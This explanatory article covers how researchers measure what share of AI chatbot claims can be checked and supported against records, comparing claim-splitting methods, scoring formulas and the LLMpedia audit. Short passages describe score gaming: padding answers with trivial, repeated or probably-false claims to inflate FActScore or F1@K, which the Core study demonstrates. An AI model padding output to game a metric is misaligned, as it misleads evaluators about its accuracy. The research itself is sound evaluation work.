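# Measuring what fraction of an AI system's claims can be checked against external records

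## What it means for an AI claim to be checkable

An AI system's answer usually contains many claims, or statements that a reader can judge individually. A claim is checkable if a reader can compare it with a record, meaning any source outside the system's output, such as an encyclopedia article or a web page that the answer cites. No record could settle other claims, such as opinions and advice. Since the early 2020s, researchers have developed ways to count how many of a system's claims are checkable and how many of those the records support. These counts help people decide how much to rely on AI. They are also relevant to the prediction that people will trust AI less as a larger share of its output becomes uncheckable.

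Claims are counted individually because longer stretches of text mix correct and incorrect claims. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) compared biographies written by chatbots with Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not, which a single verdict per sentence would hide. Methods for splitting text into claims differ, and the choice of method affects every number below.

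Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a small town's railway station, and the answer splits into 20 claims. Four are opinions ("the station is the prettiest on the line"), and the other 16 are checkable. A verifier, the person or model that compares claims with records, finds support for 11 of them, including the claim that the station opened in 1871. The county archive contradicts one claim, giving 1964 rather than 1962 as the year the station closed. The last four, including the claim that the first stationmaster had been a ship's carpenter, stay unresolved because nothing the verifier consults settles them. Ten of the 16 checkable claims carry a citation, and the cited page supports the claim in eight cases. The verifier confirms the other three supported claims from other records.

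Verifiers draw on several kinds of record:

- Reference works, such as Wikipedia or a medical guideline, collect general statements of fact.
- Cited pages are the sources that an answer itself offers for its claims.
- Bibliographic indexes, such as PubMed, list publications and so help to show whether a referenced work exists.
- Execution logs list the commands that a software agent ran and what came back.
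- Signed file histories, such as those in the C2PA format for media files, describe where a file came from and how it changed.

### Four separate questions

Discussions of AI accuracy often run together four questions about a claim:

1. Is it the kind of claim that some record could confirm or contradict?
2. Has anyone found a record that bears on it?
3. Does that record support it?
4. Is the claim true?

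A verifier can tell whether a sentence contains a checkable claim from its wording and context, before searching for evidence. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had annotators mark which sentences in chatbot answers contained such a claim. They told the annotators to ignore whether the sentence was true, whether evidence for it existed and whether it had a citation, and to judge only whether it was specific enough for a fact-checker to know what evidence to look for. By this standard, "Technological progress should be inclusive" is not checkable because it is an opinion, and "AI could lead to advancements in healthcare" is not checkable because it is speculation. Many sentences contain both checkable and uncheckable parts. In "John, the CEO of Company X, is a notable example of strong leadership", the checkable claim is that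 John is the CEO of Company X.

Other definitions are similar. *AFaCTA* (2024), which describes a tool for finding factual claims, treats an opinion as a subjective judgment based on facts that a reader can verify. Under the criteria in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a vague claim is not verifiable, such as a statement about "the war" that leaves open which war. The claim about the ship's carpenter passes all these tests. It names a person's role and previous trade, which a staff file or an old newspaper could confirm.

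A claim can be checkable in principle even if no record exists to check it against. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, point out that nobody can know whether evidence is available without searching for it, so systems that pick out checkable claims often leave availability aside. *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024) tested whether a classifier could predict, from the text of a medical claim alone, whether a search would find evidence. On the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the classifier reached 0.82 for claims that had evidence and 0.27 for claims that had none. At least for that model, wording was a poor guide to which claims would stay unresolved.

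### Why a missing record does not refute a claim

The right way to treat gaps in a collection of facts is what database researchers call the open-world assumption, under which a missing statement may still be true. The closed-world assumption treats any missing statement as false. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database entry on Marie Curie. The entry lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenships and her Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Asked whether Curie was an Australian citizen, a closed-world reader would answer "no" and an open-world reader "unknown". The closed-world answer happens to be right, but the same rule would also lead to the false conclusion that she did not win the chemistry prize.

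The open-world rule can leave even an implausible claim undecided. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. If a database lists 500 Dylan songs but not the anthem, the answer is still only "maybe", unless the database names a different composer for it. A missing entry does count against a claim when the collection is complete, as in Razniewski and colleagues' example of a company database that lists every employee. If the railway in the invented example had kept a complete register of stationmasters with their former trades, and no ship's carpenter appeared in it, the verifier could mark the claim as contradicted.

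Published evaluations do not always separate claims that a record contradicts from claims it does not mention. Min and colleagues labeled each relevant claim either supported or not supported, so the second label covered both cases. One unsupported claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, but neither Wikipedia page mentions the other. That is fairly good evidence that the claim is false, since an encyclopedia would probably list a notable film role. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page does not mention. This omission is very weak evidence against the claim, because encyclopedias often leave out charitable donations.

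### Why a supporting record does not make a claim true

Support is a relation between a claim and a particular record. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for it by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree to "According to P, s", where P is a source and s is a statement. For example, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes the test, although the reader has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether statements are factual, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures.

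*A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026), a work of philosophy, holds that a proposition's truth depends on the facts. Evidence gives a basis for estimating whether the proposition fits those facts, but does not determine what they are. The work also says that being recorded or widely accepted is not enough to make an assertion scientific evidence. Someone still has to assess its source and reliability.

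Even good reference works contain contradictions. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) checked 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia against the rest of the encyclopedia and confirmed 23 contradictions, or 3.3%. The paper treats this figure as a lower bound because its search can miss some. It also found that 7.3% of the claims labeled "Supports" in FEVEROUS, a standard collection of test claims for fact-checking software, conflict with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. In one case, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dates the title to 1492, the year of his birth. A verifier who stops at the first matching passage can therefore reach either verdict. Similarly, if a county archive has the wrong closing date for a station,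 a claim that the archive contradicts may be true.

Some records are also deliberately false. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, papers that had not been peer reviewed. As she recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, the text stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. By April 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". A peer-reviewed journal article then cited it as an emerging condition. A verifier who accepted any paper as a record,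 including preprints, would have marked Copilot's claim as supported by the two preprints, and later by the journal article as well.

### The shares and how to compute them

N is the number of claims in an answer, and K is the number that are checkable. The checkable claims divide into S supported, X contradicted and U unresolved, so K = S + X + U. In the railway example, N = 20, K = 16, S = 11, X = 1 and U = 4.

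| Measure | Formula | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable share | K / N | 16/20 = 80% |
| Supported share | S / K | 11/16 = 69% |
| Unresolved share | U / K | 4/16 = 25% |
| Factual precision | S / (S + X) | 11/12 = 92% |
| Citation recall | claims that their own citations fully support / claims needing support | 8/16 = 50% |
| Citation precision | citations that support their claim / all citations | 8/10 = 80% |

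The two citation figures assume that every checkable claim needs support and that each cited claim has one citation.

A single answer therefore scores 80%, 69%, 92% or 50%, and all four figures are correct. The gap between 69% and 92% comes entirely from the four unresolved claims, which count against the answer in the supported share and drop out of factual precision. The two measures are linked:

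supported share = factual precision × (1 − unresolved share)

In the example, the records settle 12 of the 16 checkable claims (0.75) and support 11 of those 12 (0.92), so the supported share is 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69. This share can fall because the system makes more errors or because the records settle fewer claims, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. It can also differ from the share of claims that are true. If all 12 verdicts are right, between 11 and 15 of the 16 checkable claims are true, or 69% to 94%, depending on the four unsettled claims.

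Real measurements show similar gaps. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had people compare 320 claims from model-written texts with Google search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and were inconclusive for 135, so the supported share was 55% and factual precision was 95%. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared a random sample with Wikipedia. Precision was 97.1%, but Wikipedia supported only 68.4% of the claims. It contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unresolved. Saeed and Razniewski note that a claim nobody can verify today may be confirmed or refuted later, so an unresolved share is specific to the date of the check.

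Papers name these measures differently, so published figures are easy to misread. Min and colleagues define "factual precision" as supported claims divided by all the claims in an answer, which would give the railway answer 11/20, or 55%, instead of 92%. Their formula and those in the table weight every claim equally, so an error about a closing date counts as much as an error about a drug dose.

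The checkable share depends heavily on what people ask. In a sample of 50 chatbot responses, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found only 12 that contained factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings or general questions of politics and morals, so a low checkable share may simply mean that users wanted advice.

Citation recall is the strictest measure because it counts a claim only if the answer itself cites adequate support for it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better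 passages, the fully supported figure rose to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from the choice of quotations. The railway answer has a milder version of this problem, since records exist for 11 of its claims but only eight have adequate citations.

Users can interpret the same percentage in different ways. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence scores. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, others the proportion of the answer that was accurate, and others the proportion that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations within one interview. A label of "80%" on the railway answer could refer to its checkable share or its citation precision, and neither is the chance that the answer is right.

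### The trust hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a growing share of uncheckable AI claims predicts a loss of trust in AI, among users or among institutions such as courts and publishers. The reasoning is that people who have nothing to compare a claim with can judge it only by the system's general reputation, and may grow wary as such claims accumulate. Trust here means what people say they believe about a system. It can change independently of reliance, which is whether they act on the system's output.

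"Uncheckable" is ambiguous in this sentence. In the narrow sense, it covers claims of a kind that no record could settle, which are 4 of the 20 claims in the railway answer (20%). In the wider sense, it also includes the unresolved claims, bringing the total to 8 of 20 (40%). The wider sense fits the reasoning better, since few people would lose trust in a chatbot for giving an opinion, such as that a station is pretty.

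Testing the hypothesis requires a measurement of the unresolved share, evidence that it is growing, and a link between that growth and trust. The measurement has to use the same method each time, or a change of formula could be mistaken for a trend. Evidence of growth also has to separate changes in AI systems from changes in subject matter. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper to Saeed and Razniewski's, follows one model's articles from a single starting subject to more obscure ones. The proportion of supported claims falls from 94.0% to 56.0%, while the proportion of false claims stays under 2%. The model stays the same, but Wikipedia covers the more obscure subjects less. If people began asking chatbots about more obscure subjects, the unresolved share would rise even if the chatbots had not changed.

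The link to trust is the least certain of the three, and making claims checkable could even reduce trust. Warren and colleagues asked their interviewees to imagine a chatbot that was highly confident in a wrong answer. One said he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again. A false claim that nobody can check may never provoke this reaction, because people need a record to discover the error. In the same researchers' experiment with 5,151 people, confidence scores and source labels slightly shifted first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

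## Splitting an answer into claims and picking out the checkable ones

Someone divided the railway answer into 20 claims, but a different method could have found 12 or 35 in the same text. Splitting the answer and picking out the checkable claims therefore sets the denominator of every share before a verifier looks at any record.

Suppose the answer contains the sentence "It opened in 1871 under a stationmaster who had been a ship's carpenter, and it is still the prettiest station on the line." The work has three steps:

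1. Split the sentence. This gives "It opened in 1871", "Its first stationmaster had been a ship's carpenter" and "It is still the prettiest station on the line".
2. Make each piece understandable alone. "It" becomes the name of the station, since nobody can search for the opening date of "it".
3. Drop what no record could settle, which is the opinion about prettiness.

Two of the three pieces remain. A coarser split would keep the date and the carpenter in one claim, and a verifier who could confirm only the date would have to leave the whole claim unresolved. A finer split would add "The station had a stationmaster", which is almost certainly right but uninformative.

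### From FActScore to Claimify

Min and colleagues established the usual approach in 2023 with FActScore. A language model split each biography written by a chatbot into claims, human annotators corrected the split, and a second group checked the claims against Wikipedia. A chatbot's score is the proportion of supported claims in each answer, averaged over the prompts it answers. FActScore treats every claim as checkable. This is partly why the researchers chose biographies, which consist mostly of specific, objective statements.

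Even biographies didn't fully fit that assumption. The annotators marked about 16% of the pieces from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine, as irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. These pieces still counted in the denominator. Without them, PerplexityAI's score would have been about 85% instead of 71.5%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, followed in 2024 and replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, which covers far more subjects. It kept FActScore's examples of how to split a sentence and added two steps. The first replaces vague references such as "he" with names, and the second decides whether each claim is worth checking. Song and colleagues found that the second added step threw out some verifiable claims, and that the splitting step produced personal remarks ("My grandpa assembled a TV") and trivia ("3.2 is a number").

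VeriScore, their own method from the same year, extracts only verifiable claims from the start. Its guidelines define such a claim as describing a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. It therefore keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim. The language model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns, and it skips advice, fiction and opinions. Three people compared lists of claims from VeriScore and SAFE, looking for the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments.

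A single unsupported detail makes a whole claim unsupported, so longer claims are more likely to fail. Some statements can't be shortened without losing their point, though. One example from Song and colleagues is the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

All these methods are slow because they call a language model many times per answer, and evaluating one answer can take over 100 seconds. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a single small model, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to extract claims and judge them against search results in one pass. It ran 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.94 across whole systems and 0.80 across individual answers, so it is a better substitute for ranking systems than for judging a single answer.

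Metropolitansky and Larson turned to ambiguity in Claimify (2025), which they developed at Microsoft. After dividing an answer into sentences, Claimify works in three stages:

- Selection removes sentences that contain nothing verifiable and trims the opinions from mixed ones.
- Disambiguation looks for sentences with more than one plausible meaning. If the surrounding text settles the meaning, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards it.
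- Decomposition turns what remains into claims that make sense on their own.

A blog post about Microsoft's *Claimify* method applies it to an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o about the problems of emerging markets. A simple splitting prompt found 30 claims and Claimify found 31, but the lists were quite different. The simple prompt included opinions, such as that comprehensive strategies should consider food security, which Claimify left out. Claimify also discarded a sentence in which the U.N. found that contaminated water had made people ill in Derna, Libya, "highlighting the need for improved water management", because readers can't tell whether the U.N. or the writer drew that last conclusion. The caution is reasonable, but it left a checkable finding about illness out of the count.

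Claimify also produced six claims from one vague sentence that compared the challenges of Afghanistan and Sudan to Libya's. One claim was that Sudan had experienced challenges related to contaminated water. If the comparison is wrong, a verifier could record six errors for it.

Context matters as much as ambiguity. In Microsoft's example, a sentence says that the World Trade Organization has supported trade barriers when member countries failed to meet their obligations. If a splitter drops the condition, a verifier would probably reject the resulting claim, even though the original sentence is right. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, the source sentence fully supported 99% of Claimify's claims, and Claimify was the least likely of the methods to omit context that would change a verdict.

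Versions of these methods are still in use in 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, followed VeriScore's approach with a current model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as the extractor. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), a fact-checking paper, compares a scheme with six fixed slots per claim with FActScore-style splitting. The fixed slots can break a short claim into fragments too vague to check, while FActScore-style splitting makes only as many pieces as the claim contains. Bad splits are still difficult to repair. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a language model that corrects its own split can create new compound claims while fixing old ones.

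### F1@K: being right and saying enough

A chatbot that states one safe fact and stops has a supported share of 100%. To avoid rewarding this, Song and colleagues score answers with F1@K, a measure they took from SAFE. For an answer with C extracted claims, of which S are supported:

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

P is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. R stands in for recall, the share of what an answer should contain that it does contain. K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for a perfect R. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models' answers to the same kind of prompt. A model's VeriScore is the average F1@K of its answers to those prompts.

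With K = 20, the railway answer has P = 11/16 = 0.69 and R = 11/20 = 0.55, which gives an F1@K of 0.61. An answer with only two claims, both supported, has P = 1 but R = 0.10, and scores 0.18.

When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (C + K). An extra claim adds 1 to the bottom, and adds 2 to the top if the verifier finds support. On average, the extra claim therefore raises the score if its chance of support is more than half the current score. For the railway answer that threshold is about 31%, so a chatbot could expect to gain by adding a claim that will probably fail. By contrast, the supported share would rise on average only if the claim's chance of support were above 69%.

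R also doesn't measure whether the claims are the ones the reader needed. K depends on which models are being compared, so the same answer can get different scores in different comparisons. With K = 10, the railway answer would score 0.81.

### How far the score moves with the splitting method

In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran three splitting methods on the same 300 medical answers. Their own method, also called MedScore, uses instructions and examples suited to medical advice. Doctors wrote the original answers on Reddit, and a language model expanded them with explanations and sympathetic remarks. GPT-4o then judged the claims from its own knowledge, and another model judged them against medical literature.

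| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Score from GPT-4o's knowledge | Score from medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

Changing only the splitting method shifts the score by 50 percentage points with one verifier and by 20 with the other. If one survey used FActScore's splits and a later one used VeriScore's, the difference in scores could be mistaken for a large improvement in chatbots.

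Huang and colleagues read the claims extracted from three of the answers. FActScore's method produced 75 claims, of which only 14 were valid. Some of the invalid claims could not be checked, such as "I spoke to your doctor". Others had lost a condition, as when a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon" became "The tests are rare". VeriScore produced only ten claims from the same answers, and nine were valid. But it found no claims in 15% of the 300 answers, although the researchers assumed that each contained at least one piece of medical information. VeriScore's 82% therefore covers only a small selection of what the answers claimed.

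The difference was even larger for human-written health answers from Yahoo, which were shorter and more colloquial. VeriScore extracted no checkable claims from 54% of them. One answer suggested starvation or laxatives for losing weight, then added that quick weight loss is never healthy. FActScore's method produced nine claims from this answer, MedScore produced three, and VeriScore produced none. Huang and colleagues recommend against relying on any single score.

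Medical advice is a hard case, but scores also vary with the splitting method for biographies, which FActScore was designed for. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied six splitting methods to biographies of 500 people by each of 12 language models. Depending on the method, the average number of pieces per biography that the original sentences supported ranged from 20.0 to 42.3. The method with the most supported pieces, based on Bertrand Russell's idea of breaking statements into simple properties and relations, gave a lower FActScore than most of the others. Wanner and colleagues still prefer it because smaller pieces make errors easier to locate.

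A splitter can also introduce its own errors, which then count against the chatbot in the final score. One of the six methods relied on grammatical parsing and turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", a statement that a Wikipedia passage is unlikely to contain. The original sentences supported only 86% of that method's pieces. Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing every piece with its source sentence and discarding those that do not follow from it. This check catches additions but not omissions. To detect omissions, *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes putting the pieces back together and checking whether they cover everything in the original.

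The wording of the instructions seems to matter less than the sample splits. Two of the methods used the same sample splits with different instructions and split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash identically.

### Trivial and repeated claims

If a chatbot added ten statements such as "The station is a building" to the railway answer, and the verifier supported them all, the supported share would rise from 69% to 81% (21/26) and the checkable share from 80% to 87% (26/30). F1@K would not prevent this, because it would also rise, from 0.61 to 0.89 with K = 20. The only protection is an extractor that excludes such statements.

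Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, tried this kind of padding on a large scale by training language models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements. Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a FActScore of 54% for its ordinary biographies, 83% for the obvious ones and 78% for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with little knowledge of most people, reached 82% with obvious statements.

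Their remedy, Core, is a filter between splitting and verification. It gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is:

weight = −log P(claim | general facts)

The general facts are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as that the person exists. "Adil Rami is a person" has a probability near 1 and so a weight near 0, while a claim about which football club he joined has a much higher weight. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. This would remove most of a list that Song and colleagues found in SAFE's output, which ran from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

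With the filter, Mistral's score fell from 83% to 36% on obvious biographies and from 78% to 22% on repetitive ones. GPT-2's score fell to under 1%. The score for ordinary biographies fell only from 54% to 50%. The filter keeps surprising claims, which are not necessarily well formed, and it worked less well on medical answers. Huang and colleagues found that it removed valid and invalid claims there at about the same rate, roughly 40%.

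### How much of a text is checkable

Few evaluations publish a checkable share, partly because methods such as VeriScore discard uncheckable claims without counting them. Desai and colleagues provide an unusually direct count. They asked AI models to guess who wrote anonymous peer reviews for the 2020 ICML machine-learning conference and to explain each guess. Four models' explanations for 5,000 of the reviews contained 107,645 separate observations. Gemini 4 Argon extracted 8,448 candidate claims about the outside world, or about 8 for every 100 observations. Most of the observations were descriptions of the review itself or speculation about the reviewer.

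This 8% would be higher under a broader definition of a record. For example, anyone with the review can check whether it uses British spelling, without a web search. The figure is better read as a measure of how often the explanations relied on facts from elsewhere. It also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations yielded 3,073 candidate claims and GPT-6.1 Sol's only 561, although both were explaining guesses about the same reviews.

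Gemini 4 Argon then used Google Search to check 5,477 of the claims. It marked 5,192 as supported, 161 as contradicted and 61 as having insufficient evidence, and it could not assess the other 63. Of the claims it could assess, 95.9% were supported. These claims were only a small part of the explanations, and a model could describe a researcher's published work accurately while wrongly naming that researcher as the reviewer. Across the full set of 15,136 reviews, the same four models named the right reviewer between 5% and 49% of the time.

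For other kinds of text, Song and colleagues report how many verifiable claims VeriScore found per sentence in GPT-4's responses. This figure can exceed 1, so it doesn't directly give the share of claims that are checkable, but it shows how much the number of verifiable claims varies with the kind of text.

| What GPT-4 wrote | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Short stories | 0.03 |
| Replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared | 0.92 |
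| Explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

The stories averaged 34 sentences, so a typical one contained about one verifiable claim. The density of verifiable claims in the replies to shared prompts was less than half that in the biographies, which suggests that tests on biographies overstate how much of everyday chatbot output people can check.

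The checkable share of advice falls somewhere in between and depends on the method used to split it into claims. In the three medical answers that Huang and colleagues read closely, 28% of the claims from FActScore's method were unverifiable, compared with 15% from MedScore's. The checkable share would then be 72% or 85%, though three answers are too few to generalize from. For the human-written Yahoo answers, they estimated that 60% of claims were verifiable with FActScore's splits and 65% with MedScore's. These estimates count suggestions as verifiable, on the view that medical literature can confirm whether a treatment is a good idea. VeriScore's rules would exclude them as advice.

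Of the 30 claims that the simple prompt extracted from the emerging-markets answer, Microsoft identifies four as opinions. Two more, about what is "crucial" for development, seem to be opinions too, so roughly 80% to 87% of that answer's claims would be checkable. The answer also contained a forecast that Argentina's annual inflation rate could double to 300%. Claimify kept it as a claim that some experts had made this estimate. A verifier can check that claim immediately by finding the experts, but checking the forecast itself would mean waiting for the inflation figures. A chatbot that attributes its predictions to other people can therefore have a higher checkable share than one that makes the same predictions in its own name.

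## Comparing claims with records and counting those left unresolved

Once an answer has been split into checkable claims, someone chooses the records, retrieves passages relevant to each claim, judges what they show about it and counts the verdicts. For example, to check a claim that a railway station opened in 1871, a verifier limited to Wikipedia would look for a date in the station's article. If the article gives none, the claim stays unresolved, even if the county archive holds the opening notice. The share of unresolved claims therefore depends on the records and the verifier as well as on the answer.

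### Two verdicts or three

A two-verdict scheme counts the railway answer's one contradicted claim and four unresolved ones as five unsupported claims. An answer with 11 supported claims and five contradicted ones would get the same score, although its readers would have much more reason to worry.

Not all three-verdict schemes define their verdicts the same way. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for scoring long answers, uses "not enough evidence" both when the search results leave part of a claim unverified and when they conflict with each other. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for testing fact-checkers, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the claim, so its "refute" label covers a substantive absence of evidence as well as contradiction. Under that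 rule, the claim about the ship's carpenter could count as refuted, and the number of refuted claims in the railway answer could rise from one to as many as five.

People also apply the same labels differently. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) had two annotators review a sample of verdicts that differed from the official labels. Both judged that 38% of these apparent errors were debatable or due to mistakes in the official labels. In a collection of climate claims, about 30% of the sampled errors were confusions between "refutes" and "not enough information".

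### Why a claim stays unresolved

A claim can stay unresolved because no record covers it, because the search missed the relevant record, or because the verifier had the right passage but failed to use it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by tracing the evidence for 293 test claims from search to verdict. The verifier, a small language model with 9 billion parameters, read at most eight passages per claim.

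The first tests used small collections built from evidence that human annotators had selected. The search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still left unresolved 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the model had all the evidence for 33 of them. The model did not decide 15 of those 33 claims. It decided the other 18, but automatic consistency rules overturned its verdicts.

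One of the test claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. In its written reasoning, the model treated the claim as refuted, but it then gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough information".

When the researchers switched to full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Repeating identical requests on the small collections also changed 20 of the 293 verdicts for no visible reason. Larger models would probably do better, and the researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But some claims clearly go unresolved because of verifier errors.

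The unresolved share is too low when a model gives verdicts that the supplied records don't support. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model received only passages that annotators had written for other claims. It should have left nearly all 300 claims unresolved, but it gave a definite verdict on 43. Of these verdicts, 27 matched the correct label, so a verdict can be correct without being based on the supplied records.

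A search can also return a page about the wrong thing, such as a station of the same name in another county. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) analyzed 250 errors by their own fact-checker and found that the main problem was retrieval failures, especially evidence about the wrong person, place or thing.

### LLMpedia

LLMpedia, the encyclopedia that AI models wrote from memory, has roughly 1.3 million articles. Saeed and Razniewski produced them with three models between January and March 2026, and a demonstration paper followed in September. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of the articles. It began with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and took later subjects from the links in each article. Filters removed duplicates and generic subjects such as "engineer".

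Checking every article would have cost too much, so the public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims per article and compared them with either the subject's Wikipedia article or up to three other web pages. Those other pages came mainly from 133 domains that Saeed and Razniewski had rated for quality, such as Britannica, Reuters and NASA.

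The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so the AI-written article could not bias the search towards pages that agreed with it. But this also means that a fact recorded only on another subject's page counts as unresolved.

GPT-4.1-nano's instructions followed the open-world rule, under which a record does not contradict a claim just by failing to mention it. As a safeguard, a program searched the explanations of "refuted" verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed any matching verdicts to unresolved. This changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

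The main results come from a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's subjects:

| Records | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported | Contradicted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Other web pages | 779 of 1,000 | 56.5% | 0.7% | 42.8% |
| Other web pages, for subjects missing from Wikipedia | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

With only two verdicts, the first row would be 68.4% supported and 31.6% unsupported. Readers could easily mistake the 31.6% for an error rate, although Wikipedia conflicts with only 1.2% of the claims.

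Each row leaves out the subjects for which the search found nothing usable. If all claims about the 433 subjects missing from Wikipedia counted as unresolved, Wikipedia would support 39% of the sample's claims, and 61% would be unresolved. The published 68.4% is a fair figure for subjects with a Wikipedia article, but it overstates how much of LLMpedia a reader could confirm on Wikipedia.

### Sound knowledge or undetected error

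The number of links between an article and Vannevar Bush is a rough measure of the article's obscurity. The share of claims that were supported fell from 94.0% at one link to 56.0% at six, while the unresolved share rose by about as much, from 4.0% to 43.0%. The one-link figures cover only ten articles, but support had already fallen to 84.6% at two links.

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false claims about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, and that the records don't cover many of its true claims. Their demonstration paper, *LLMPEDIA*, more cautiously describes the unresolved claims as "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". The cautious reading is better because undetected errors could produce the same figures. A record supports a true claim by stating it, but contradicts a false claim only if it states something incompatible.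 A short article about a minor chemist will rarely contain anything that rules out an invented award.

Consider 100 claims from articles six links away, and assume that every verdict is correct:

| | Claims that are true | True claims the records settle | False claims the records settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly sound knowledge | 98 | 56 | 1 of 2 | 56 supported, 1 contradicted, 43 unresolved |
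| Many hidden errors | 80 | 56 | 1 of 20 | 56 supported, 1 contradicted, 43 unresolved |

Both cases match the published figures, so those figures are compatible with an error rate of 2% or of 20%.

Factual precision is also weak evidence about the accuracy of unresolved claims, such as one about someone's childhood home. It was still 96.5% six links away, but it covers only claims that can be confirmed or refuted using Wikipedia. Those tend to be about more prominent facts, many of which models learn from Wikipedia itself.

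*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an AI judge looking for defects in automated transactions caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. A measured defect rate near zero therefore gave almost no information about the true rate.

The most direct test would be to draw a random sample of unresolved claims and have people look for them in better records, such as local newspapers, archives and sources in other languages. The demonstration paper has one small example, GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims, and other web pages supported five of the six left unresolved. This is encouraging, but academic conferences are unusually well documented online.

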